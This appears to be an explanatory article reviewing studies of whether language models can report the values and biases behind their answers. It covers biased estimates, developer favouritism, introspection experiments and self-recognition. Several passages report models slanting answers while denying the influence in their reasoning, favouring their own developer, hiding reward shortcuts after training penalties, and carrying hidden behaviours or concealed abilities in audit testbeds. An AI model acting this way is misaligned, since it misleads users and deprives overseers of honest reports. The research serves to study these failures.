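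That run alone doesn't prove bias, because 36 million is a reasonable estimate and each revision could have had good reasons. The evidence is that, over many runs across the nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates drifted upwards during its reasoning when a high number would bring the good donation, and downwards when a low one would. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was more explicit, writing in its reasoning on the same question that it should aim for a number above the threshold to support the good cause.

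### Counting the denials

Nobody can tell which individual answers were biased, so Betley and colleagues calculated the minimum number of biased answers that came with a denial. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 90 of 100 estimates trigger the good donation, so the bias is 0.8 and about 80 of the answers are biased. Of those 90, the reasoning contains an admission of the influence in 5, a mention of possible bias in 10, no mention of it in 15 and a denial in 60. Even if all 30 answers without a denial are biased, the other 50 biased answers must include a denial.

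By this count, admissions accounted for much of the bias in Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while denials accounted for a large share of it in the Claude models. The final answers, which are all that many users read, mostly did not mention the influence.

For closed models, researchers usually see only a summary of the reasoning. Betley and colleagues compared summaries with the full reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8, and an auditor who saw only the summaries would overrate the model's candour. In the full reasoning, the model never acknowledged the influence and almost always denied it. The summaries sometimes left out its assurances of honesty, and sometimes linked the threshold to a revision when the full reasoning had not.

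"Denial" is a slightly harsh word for some of these statements. The classification includes sentences in which the model writes that it intends to give an honest number, and these may describe its aim accurately while giving a false impression of the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models may be trying to be unbiased but lack the introspective access to notice that they are failing. They also suggest that training may have punished admissions. The first explanation is a little surprising because the falling estimates are in the model's own reasoning, where any attentive reader could notice them, so the model would hardly need introspection.

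It is also unclear which value causes the bias. The bias persisted when UNICEF replaced the unnamed good cause, which fits a preference for good outcomes. But it was at or near its strongest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. Claude models also favoured the user, though less strongly, when the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend chose the charity. Some of the bias may therefore come from a tendency to please the user.

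### Favouring the developer

A bet about giraffes is an odd thing to put in a prompt, so Betley and colleagues also tested more ordinary questions. In the question about the AI bubble, a model might reasonably think the user wanted to know about the prospects of the company they were investing in. Another question rules out this explanation. The user shares a post that tags one AI company and argues that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). The user then asks how likely it is that any company will get there with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, and their reasoning almost never mentioned a possible bias. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI on either question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

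Claude was more forthcoming about the AI bubble and often noted a conflict of interest. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that Anthropic had made it and advised some scepticism, then put the chance of a burst at 45%. The median estimate was 50% when the prompt named other companies. The warning is useful, but it would have been just as appropriate in an unbiased answer, and users can't correct the estimate with it because it doesn't include the direction or size of any bias.

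The experiment closest to slant in ordinary prose concerned a job offer. A user had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer from another, with better pay and a small team to lead but duller work. The user asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with two-sentence summaries. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry about the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favored leaving more when the offer came from Anthropic, averaging 60 on a scale from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave), compared with 53 when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

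Selective facts and loaded framing can slant a list of papers, as they did the answer about the driving charge, but a reader who sees only one list cannot notice them.

Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer and 6.1% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its slant was also larger when Anthropic made the offer, so the warnings at least appeared more often where they were needed. Most of the other models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of cases.

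A low score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean a model keeps its values out of its answers. GPT models may have a weaker preference for OpenAI than Claude models have for Anthropic. Betley and colleagues also developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison. The company biases were small, and newer models generally showed less bias across the tasks.

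### Choices that were supposed to be random

A model that can state a value correctly may still fail to report that value's influence on its answers. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Most value questionnaires match behaviour far less closely, yet random picks should not have correlated with the ratings. The models usually presented their picks as random, or as the best attempt at randomness a language model could make.

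When GPT-5.5 could use a clock that showed microseconds, its correlation fell only to 0.53. The model often saw the digits before deciding how to turn them into a choice. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias on this task at their highest reasoning setting.

The picks were not random, but the ratings might reflect what the models think is good for the friends instead of what the models prefer. Betley and colleagues found that preference ratings usually predicted the picks better than ratings of user welfare did, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out.

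### Stated and inferred priorities

The experiments so far vary one detail at a time. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used options that differed in several ways at once and tested whether a model could name the difference that mattered most. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

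In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), safety and durability. It then named the attribute that mattered most to its choice. Other sets concerned policies and software. From the choices on 400 training problems in each set, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight the model gave to each attribute:

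log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here p is the probability of choosing drug A, dᵢ is the number of steps by which A leads B on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The term β₀ represents any general preference for whichever option is labeled A.

In an invented example, a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2, safety 0.9 and adherence 0.4, with β₀ = 0. Drug A is one step better than drug B on efficacy, two steps worse on safety and one step worse on adherence, and the drugs are equally durable. The contributions are +1.2, −1.8 and −0.4, which add up to −1.0, so the model should choose B about 73% of the time. Safety contributes most to that choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight. If the model chooses B, its report matches the inferred priority if it names safety, but not if it names adherence.

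On new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Picking one of the four at random would match 25% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes carelessly.

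The 61.0% figure probably understates how accurate the reports were. The inferred attribute is the one that best supports the predicted choice, and about a fifth of the predictions were wrong. In those cases, a model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice was very unlikely to name the inferred attribute. If none of those reports matched, the match rate among correctly predicted choices was 0.610 / 0.804, or about 76%.

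Close calls explain some of the remaining mismatches. When Freedman and Toni inferred the main attribute from the choice the model had actually made, the reports disagreed with it in 42.0% of the cases where the top two attributes were closest, but in only 11.0% of those where they were furthest apart. (Each group is a quarter of the cases.)

Even so, the mismatches were not just noise in the fitted weights. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The inferred attribute was usually the better guide to the model's choice, although the stated one evidently mattered too.

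GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B gave better reports on all three sets of problems when they reasoned step by step. On the policy problems, for example, GPT-5-nano's match rate rose from 55.4% to 75.0%. Ministral-3-14B's match rate fell with reasoning, but that comparison used two separately trained versions of the model. All four models are small, and the task is much simpler than writing an article, where nobody can list all the considerations beforehand.

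### Imagining ignorance and consulting a copy

A model that knew how a detail had influenced its answer should be able to say what it would have answered without that detail. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 in January 2026. They wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each question had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race.

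Their method measures bias in a single case. A model's response is

log(P(yes) / P(no))

and its bias is the response to the full version minus the response to the version without race and gender, which serves as the blinded answer. For a model that is undecided when blinded, a shift of 3.85 would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to about 98%. For a model that is already almost certain, the same shift might make no practical difference.

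Christian and Mazor then tried several instructions intended to bring the model's responses closer to the blinded ones. These are the average distances that remained, regardless of direction:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Judge only a redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
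| Answer as you would if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction increased the distance, and asking the model to imagine not knowing increased it most. In one scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but favoured women by 1.95 when it tried to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. An audit of group averages alone could have missed much of this, because the instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups.

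Some of the distance may come from the instructions themselves. Asking both models to imagine not knowing the information made them more likely to say "yes", particularly where the blinded answer was "no", and almost any added sentence could have some effect. Even so, a user who wanted to know what the model would have decided without the information would have done better to take its original decision than to ask it.

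Consulting a copy worked much better. When Christian and Mazor gave the models the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted version, both models mostly adopted it. This brought their responses closer to the blinded ones than they had been without any instruction, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. When the models were asked to answer as if they didn't know, without being given this answer, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%, and both sometimes left gendered pronouns in the text they gave the copy.

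The same approach partly worked for sycophancy. In 60 disputes between a user and someone else, both models favoured whichever side the prompt gave to the user. A copy of GPT-4.1 that didn't know which side was the user's also judged the disputes. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a model that doesn't know where its own leaning comes from could also treat the copy's verdict as one piece of evidence and give it less weight when the two conflict.

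Hiding information also reduced bias in one of Betley and colleagues' tests, where coding agents chose the best of four answers in a file. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models, and the agents favoured answers attributed to more prestigious ones. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) but not in Codex (running GPT-5.4). Telling them exactly which columns to load removed it in both.

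Comparing a model with a copy that lacks some piece of information can only reveal the influence of what somebody thought to remove. The copy also has the same values as the original. A copy of Claude that hasn't seen the name "Anthropic" can show how much the name changed an estimate, but if Claude leans left on every question about traffic, the copy will too, and comparing their answers won't reveal the slant.

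### When training discourages admissions

Reading a model's reasoning would be a simpler check if the reasoning reliably mentioned what influenced the answer, but training can make it less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

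According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and was not part of any production model. Language about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

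This result is about shortcuts, not values, and it doesn't show that a similar penalty made Claude deny its bias about giraffes. Anthropic has reported similar accidents in its own training, but they affected about 0.1% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 and less than 0.01% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models still gave biased estimates without admitting it, so Betley and colleagues consider these accidents an unlikely explanation.

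## Experiments in which researchers planted what was to be reported

Nobody knows how far Claude's values moved any one estimate of the giraffes' spots, so the model's report about that estimate can't be fully checked. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a trait or an internal state in a model and asking about it. They then know the right answer without consulting readers or graders, and if the trait is arbitrary, it can't be guessed from general knowledge about AI assistants. They can also change what they planted and see whether the report changes too, which tests whether the report is grounded.

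### Traits planted by fine-tuning

Jan Betley, who later co-wrote the study of value leakage, used this design with colleagues in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that favoured risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a small guaranteed one. No example stated that the model liked risk, but when asked in a new conversation how it chose between lotteries, a model could answer "risk-seeking". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that the training may simply have taught the model to call itself risk-seeking as well as to favour risky choices. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to write insecure code and models trained to steer a user into saying a particular word.

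Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a tiny change to a model is enough to produce these self-descriptions. A model processes text in successive layers, and the weights of each layer form large tables of numbers. The smallest change they tried affects one table, W, in one layer:

new W = W + c · b aᵀ

Here b is a single column of numbers, aᵀ is a single row and c is a constant. A table with 4,000 rows and 14,000 columns has 56 million entries, but this change has only 18,000 adjustable numbers. Bozoukov and colleagues compared it with a change that used 32 such columns and rows in every layer. These are the shares of answers that correctly described the planted trait:

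| Planted trait (model, all from 2024) | Smallest change, one layer | Larger change, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks (Gemma 2 9B) | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" (Gemma 2 27B) | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" (Gemma 2 27B) | 56% | 68% |

Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, which are its internal values while it processes a text, worked nearly as well.

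This ease makes the reports weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A change that pushes a model towards the idea of risk could affect both its gambles and its one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical case in which someone stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model correctly answers "love" without having recognised anything about its own state. One could test the risk-trained models by asking them how other people choose between lotteries. If a model called everyone risk-seeking, its description of itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

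The changes were also specific to each trait. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the change for risk to questions about insecure code, or the reverse, at most 22% of answers described the trait being asked about. A model that correctly describes one planted trait may therefore not have gained a general ability to describe itself.

### Comparing reported weights with actual ones

A model that has to choose between "risk" and "safety" can be right by luck half the time. Plunkett and colleagues planted something much harder to guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each of them five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices per character. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

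score = Σ wᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and wᵢ is the weight. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples. Common sense was no help either, because Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights from 50 new choices per character, using the kind of regression described earlier for the choices between drugs. In separate conversations, the models imagined making a choice and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, without stating the choice. Here is an invented result for Macbeth:

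| Attribute | Weight inferred from choices | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +80 | +40 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | +20 |
| Natural light | −40 | −70 |
| Walkability | +30 | +60 |
| Quiet | −10 | −50 |

Both columns average zero, so the Pearson correlation is

r = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²) = 7,100 / √(12,600 × 13,000) ≈ 0.55

The report has the right sign for four attributes out of five, but its error about ceilings can reverse the predicted choice. Suppose flat A is larger than flat B by a quarter of the possible range, has higher ceilings by half the range and is otherwise the same. Under the actual weights, A's score minus B's is 80 × 0.25 − 60 × 0.5 = −10, so the model chooses B. Under the reported weights, the difference is 40 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.5 = +20, so anyone who relied on the report would expect the model to choose A.

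The real correlations, over all 500 weights, were about as high as in this example:

| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained only on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that general knowledge explains almost none of the accuracy. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting the weights behind their own decisions.

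Training on reports also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the most encouraging result here for slant that comes from ordinary training. But these preferences were not random, so common sense could again explain the result. Any model that knows most people like cheap refrigerators could choose cheap ones and report that price matters.

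Whether these are self-reports is also debatable. The models learned how Macbeth chooses flats, and they may have described his tastes as they would any fictional character's. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting.

### How reports become accurate

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints saved at different stages of training. At checkpoint 1,000, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for reports to 0.83. The training examples contained only choices.

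The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become accurate. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. The delay didn't appear in Gemma 4 31B. Still, a model can evidently learn a preference well before it can describe it, so a developer who fine-tunes a model and then asks it which way it leans might get an out-of-date description.

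Atkinson and colleagues think the reports became accurate because the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network. At the later checkpoint, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than before. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a mechanism that puts information into words can't use a preference computed in a later layer. In line with this, when the researchers let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate.

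They then tested whether accurate reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on for the early checkpoint and an identical one for the late checkpoint. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only the late ones reported their weights accurately. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing, which gives a list of scores u, and how much it contributed to reporting, which gives a list v. They compared the two lists by their cosine similarity:

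u · v / (|u| |v|)

This measure is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if their contributions to the two tasks are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36). Layer 38 contributed most to reporting in both groups. It also contributed most to choosing in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones layer 49 did.

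To check for a causal link, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the add-on's effect.

This is good evidence that a report can be grounded in the preference it describes, and the test doesn't require anyone to read the report. But all the accurate models came from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the 32 pairs repeat a single comparison between two checkpoints that may differ in other ways. The two groups' similarity scores also overlapped, so a low score can't show that a particular model's report is ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be right for the wrong reasons.

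### Planting a thought

Instead of training a trait into a model, researchers can alter its activations while it is running. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, with Claude models up to Opus 4.1, from 2025. To plant the concept "bread", Lindsey first asked the model to talk about bread and recorded its activations just before the answer. Subtracting the average activations for many other words left a list of numbers, v, that represents bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. Meanwhile, Lindsey added the list to the activations h at one layer:

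new h = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without adding anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent response that reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 control trials, so guessing can't explain its successes. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and remarked that the ocean was calm.

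The explanation beforehand also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the model seemed to recognise the concept in only 2 of 50 trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model disowns a reply that someone else wrote for it. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activations while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the same concept after the reply.

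The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation. This is evidence of a grounded report about intention, but reporting that a word was intended is different from recognizing that it is loaded. A model could correctly report that it meant to write "grumble" about the motoring groups and still rate the description as neutral.

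Post-training strongly affects such reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not any had been injected. After post-training, it gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of thoughts injected at one strength. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model trained to disclaim political opinions might also deny a slant that it could otherwise report.

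### Whether models notice the injection or just something odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that Lindsey's trials can't show what the model detected. Only the injections made the model's state unusual, so a model that merely detected something odd would give the same answers as one that detected a change to its activations.

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. The researchers then asked the models to identify whether there had been an injection, a manipulation through the text or no manipulation. Llama did about as well as chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen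 mostly answered that nothing had happened.

They found a related problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who used examples to teach models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that used only the words of the input predicted the labels at least as well, so the models may have relied on the prompt. Models apparently did the same when reporting their sampling temperature.

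Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. They conclude only that Lindsey's design can't establish introspection in models, not that models lack it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replied in September, in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, with a task that kept the text fixed. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". On average, Llama 3.1 8B found the right place in 44% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Guessing among the ten would give 10%. Llama also reported a place in 37% of trials with no injection, so its reports of an injection were not very reliable.

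Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which place it named. When they combined signals from injections at two different places, the model named the place that the later heads' signals came from in 38 to 40% of trials and the other place in 3 to 5%. An internal path evidently connects the injection to the report. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

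That answers part of the objection, but locating a change may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected changes into one of nine sentences read by OLMo 3 32B. Before training, when the model's weights were random, a simple classifier reading its activations found the sentence 37.2% of the time. Early in pretraining, the classifier succeeded 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Because the injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, a model could learn to report it without having wider access to its own processing.

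The most important limitation for slant is that all these models were reporting a departure from their normal state. If a model leans left whenever it writes about traffic, that lean is its normal state, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would not detect it.

### Training a model to give grounded reports

Tang, Kim and colleagues showed in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) that training a model on correct self-reports can mislead. They trained small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the real values well on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers.

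Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron is active when a model processes French text. The model can learn to report a high activation whenever it sees French, without reading the neuron. If someone sets the neuron to zero but leaves the text in French, the model still reports a high activation. Its reports are accurate in ordinary use but not grounded. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

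Their remedy was to replace the neuron's value at random during training as well, and to reward the model for reporting the replacement. The training minimised

L = wLₙ + (1 − w)Lᵣ + βD

where Lₙ is the error on natural values, Lᵣ is the error on replaced values and D measures how far the model's ordinary predictions have drifted from the original model's. The weights w and β balance the three. Reports then followed the replacements much better, without becoming less accurate on natural values. The advantage on natural values was largest for text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where ordinary fine-tuning had done worse.

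The improvement extended to other positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training. Tang and colleagues could cover more neurons by adding training data for each one, but a model trained this way can't report a signal that nobody included. To train a model to report slant, researchers would first have to find the internal signals that produce it, and by then they might be able to read those signals directly.

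### Slant acquired in ordinary training

The planted traits are unusually easy to describe. The examples of risky choice all push the model in the same direction, and Macbeth's preferences among flats consist of five numbers. Ordinary training pushes a model in many directions at once, and nobody writes down the resulting slant, which no single phrase like "risk-seeking" describes. The model may lean left on rents and right on policing, and on some topics its slant may appear only in what it leaves out.

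The form of the question also made the planted traits easier to report. Bozoukov and colleagues asked whether a model wrote secure or insecure code, so the question specified the kind of trait to look for. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with planted behaviours described them correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. A user who asks "does this lean left or right?" also specifies the kind of slant to look for, and may never learn that the text also favours car owners over bus passengers.

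Shenoy and colleagues then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, on many copies of a model with different planted behaviours, to make each copy describe its own. With the adapter, the rate for new behaviours of the same general kinds reached 77.3% in Qwen3-14B. They also tried an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as opposing AI regulation and promoting Russia's interests. These models had also been trained not to confess. An AI investigator that could use the adapter and had ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method.

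The adapter worked less well on behaviours the model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. When models acquired the behaviours after the adapter had been trained, 22% and 26% of answers described them correctly, compared with only 8% and 10% when models had them from the start. A slant from ordinary training resembles the second case, since every copy of the model shares it and comparing copies does not reveal it.

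One test model had learned 52 behaviours, all serving a hidden aim of scoring well with a flawed grading system. It disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim. A model might similarly list several loaded words it tends to use without reporting that they all favour the same side.

The adapter also produced many false reports, particularly on the original model, where it often named behaviours from its training examples. On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of answers mentioned this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models without it. If one model in ten hides its abilities, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to about 19%. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapter makes models introspect.

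These experiments show that a model can sometimes give an accurate and even grounded report of something researchers trained into it. They give little reason to expect such reports of diffuse traits without special training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, direct self-reports of behaviour that nobody had planted were almost useless.

In a closer test, researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on large collections of articles that lean by different amounts on different topics, mixed with plenty of unrelated text. They could then ask each copy how it leans on each topic, without showing it any articles, and have people rate new articles it writes. For each topic, they would fit a straight line across the copies, as for the shifted and halved reports. A slope near 1 would mean that the reports follow the planted slant, while a slope near 0 would mean that every copy describes itself in much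 the same way, however it writes.

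## Whether models recognise their own text

A model can judge the slant of an unlabelled article by reading it. But it can only use what it knows about its own habits if it knows the article is its own. Suppose a model rates its own articles two points too far to the right and everyone else's correctly. If it has learned this about itself, it can correct the ratings of its own articles by moving them two points to the left. If it mistakes someone else's article for its own, the same correction will make an accurate rating wrong.

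*AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of models' cognitive abilities, describes recognising one's own text as an amnesic task. The model can't recall having written the text, so it has to rely on patterns in the writing.

### Three test formats

In the simplest format, the model sees its own text beside someone else's and picks the one it wrote. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many models favour whichever text comes first or last, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't control for other strategies that require no recognition, such as always picking the longer text. If two models both use this strategy on the same pairs, and one wrote the longer text in 90% of them, that model scores 90% and the other scores 10%.

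Researchers can instead show one text and ask the model whether it wrote it. The score then depends on how many of the texts are the model's own. If it wrote one in ten, it can get 90% by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy removes this advantage:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P(yes | own text) + P(no | other text)]

A model that always answers "no" has a balanced accuracy of ½(0 + 1) = 50%, as does one that always answers "yes". A model that answers "yes" for 80% of its own texts and 30% of other texts scores ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 75%.

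In the third format, the model picks the author from a list. With ten equally common authors, random guessing is right 10% of the time. A model that always names itself also scores 10% overall, even though it correctly labels every text it wrote. This format also requires the model to identify itself by name, which is a separate ability from recognising its own style.

### An early disagreement

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They based their test on the security questions companies use to verify customers. Each model wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

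Davidson and colleagues concluded that models asked to identify their own answer pick the best one, possibly because training on human preferences leads a model to treat the best answer as its own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently distinguished them but misidentified which was its own. Weaker models generally chose stronger models' answers, and the order of preference was roughly the same for all the models. It stayed much the same when the researchers asked which answer the model preferred instead of which it had written.

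Mannerisms also made some answers easier to recognise. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often partly refused before answering. When answers were limited to 100 words, Claude picked its own answer 82% of the time if it opened this way, and 62% of the time if it contained neither this opening nor a refusal. Claude's preference for good answers could explain the 62%.

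Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, reached a more positive conclusion. When shown pairs of texts, the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own summaries and continuations from human ones in all four datasets. It could often tell them from other models' texts too, but largely because its own were longer. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model mostly could not tell its own from other assistants' texts, though it could still tell them from human ones.

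The version of Llama 3 8B that had only been pretrained failed the same test. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned its own style during post-training. It may equally have learned what assistants in general sound like, since it had so much trouble telling assistants apart.

They also showed the model one text at a time, and counted a success if it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one. A model can succeed by this measure even if it rarely identifies a text as its own. The chat model scored between 52.3% and 65.8% on the four datasets, and the pretrained version stayed at about 50%.

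They then compared the chat model's activations on texts it had correctly claimed to have written with those on texts it had correctly denied writing, and took the difference as a direction. At the best layers and strengths, adding this direction to the activations made the model claim every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Adding it only while the model read a text also strongly affected the answer. The direction controls whether the model claims a text, but adding it doesn't make the claims more accurate, because the model then claims human texts as readily as its own.

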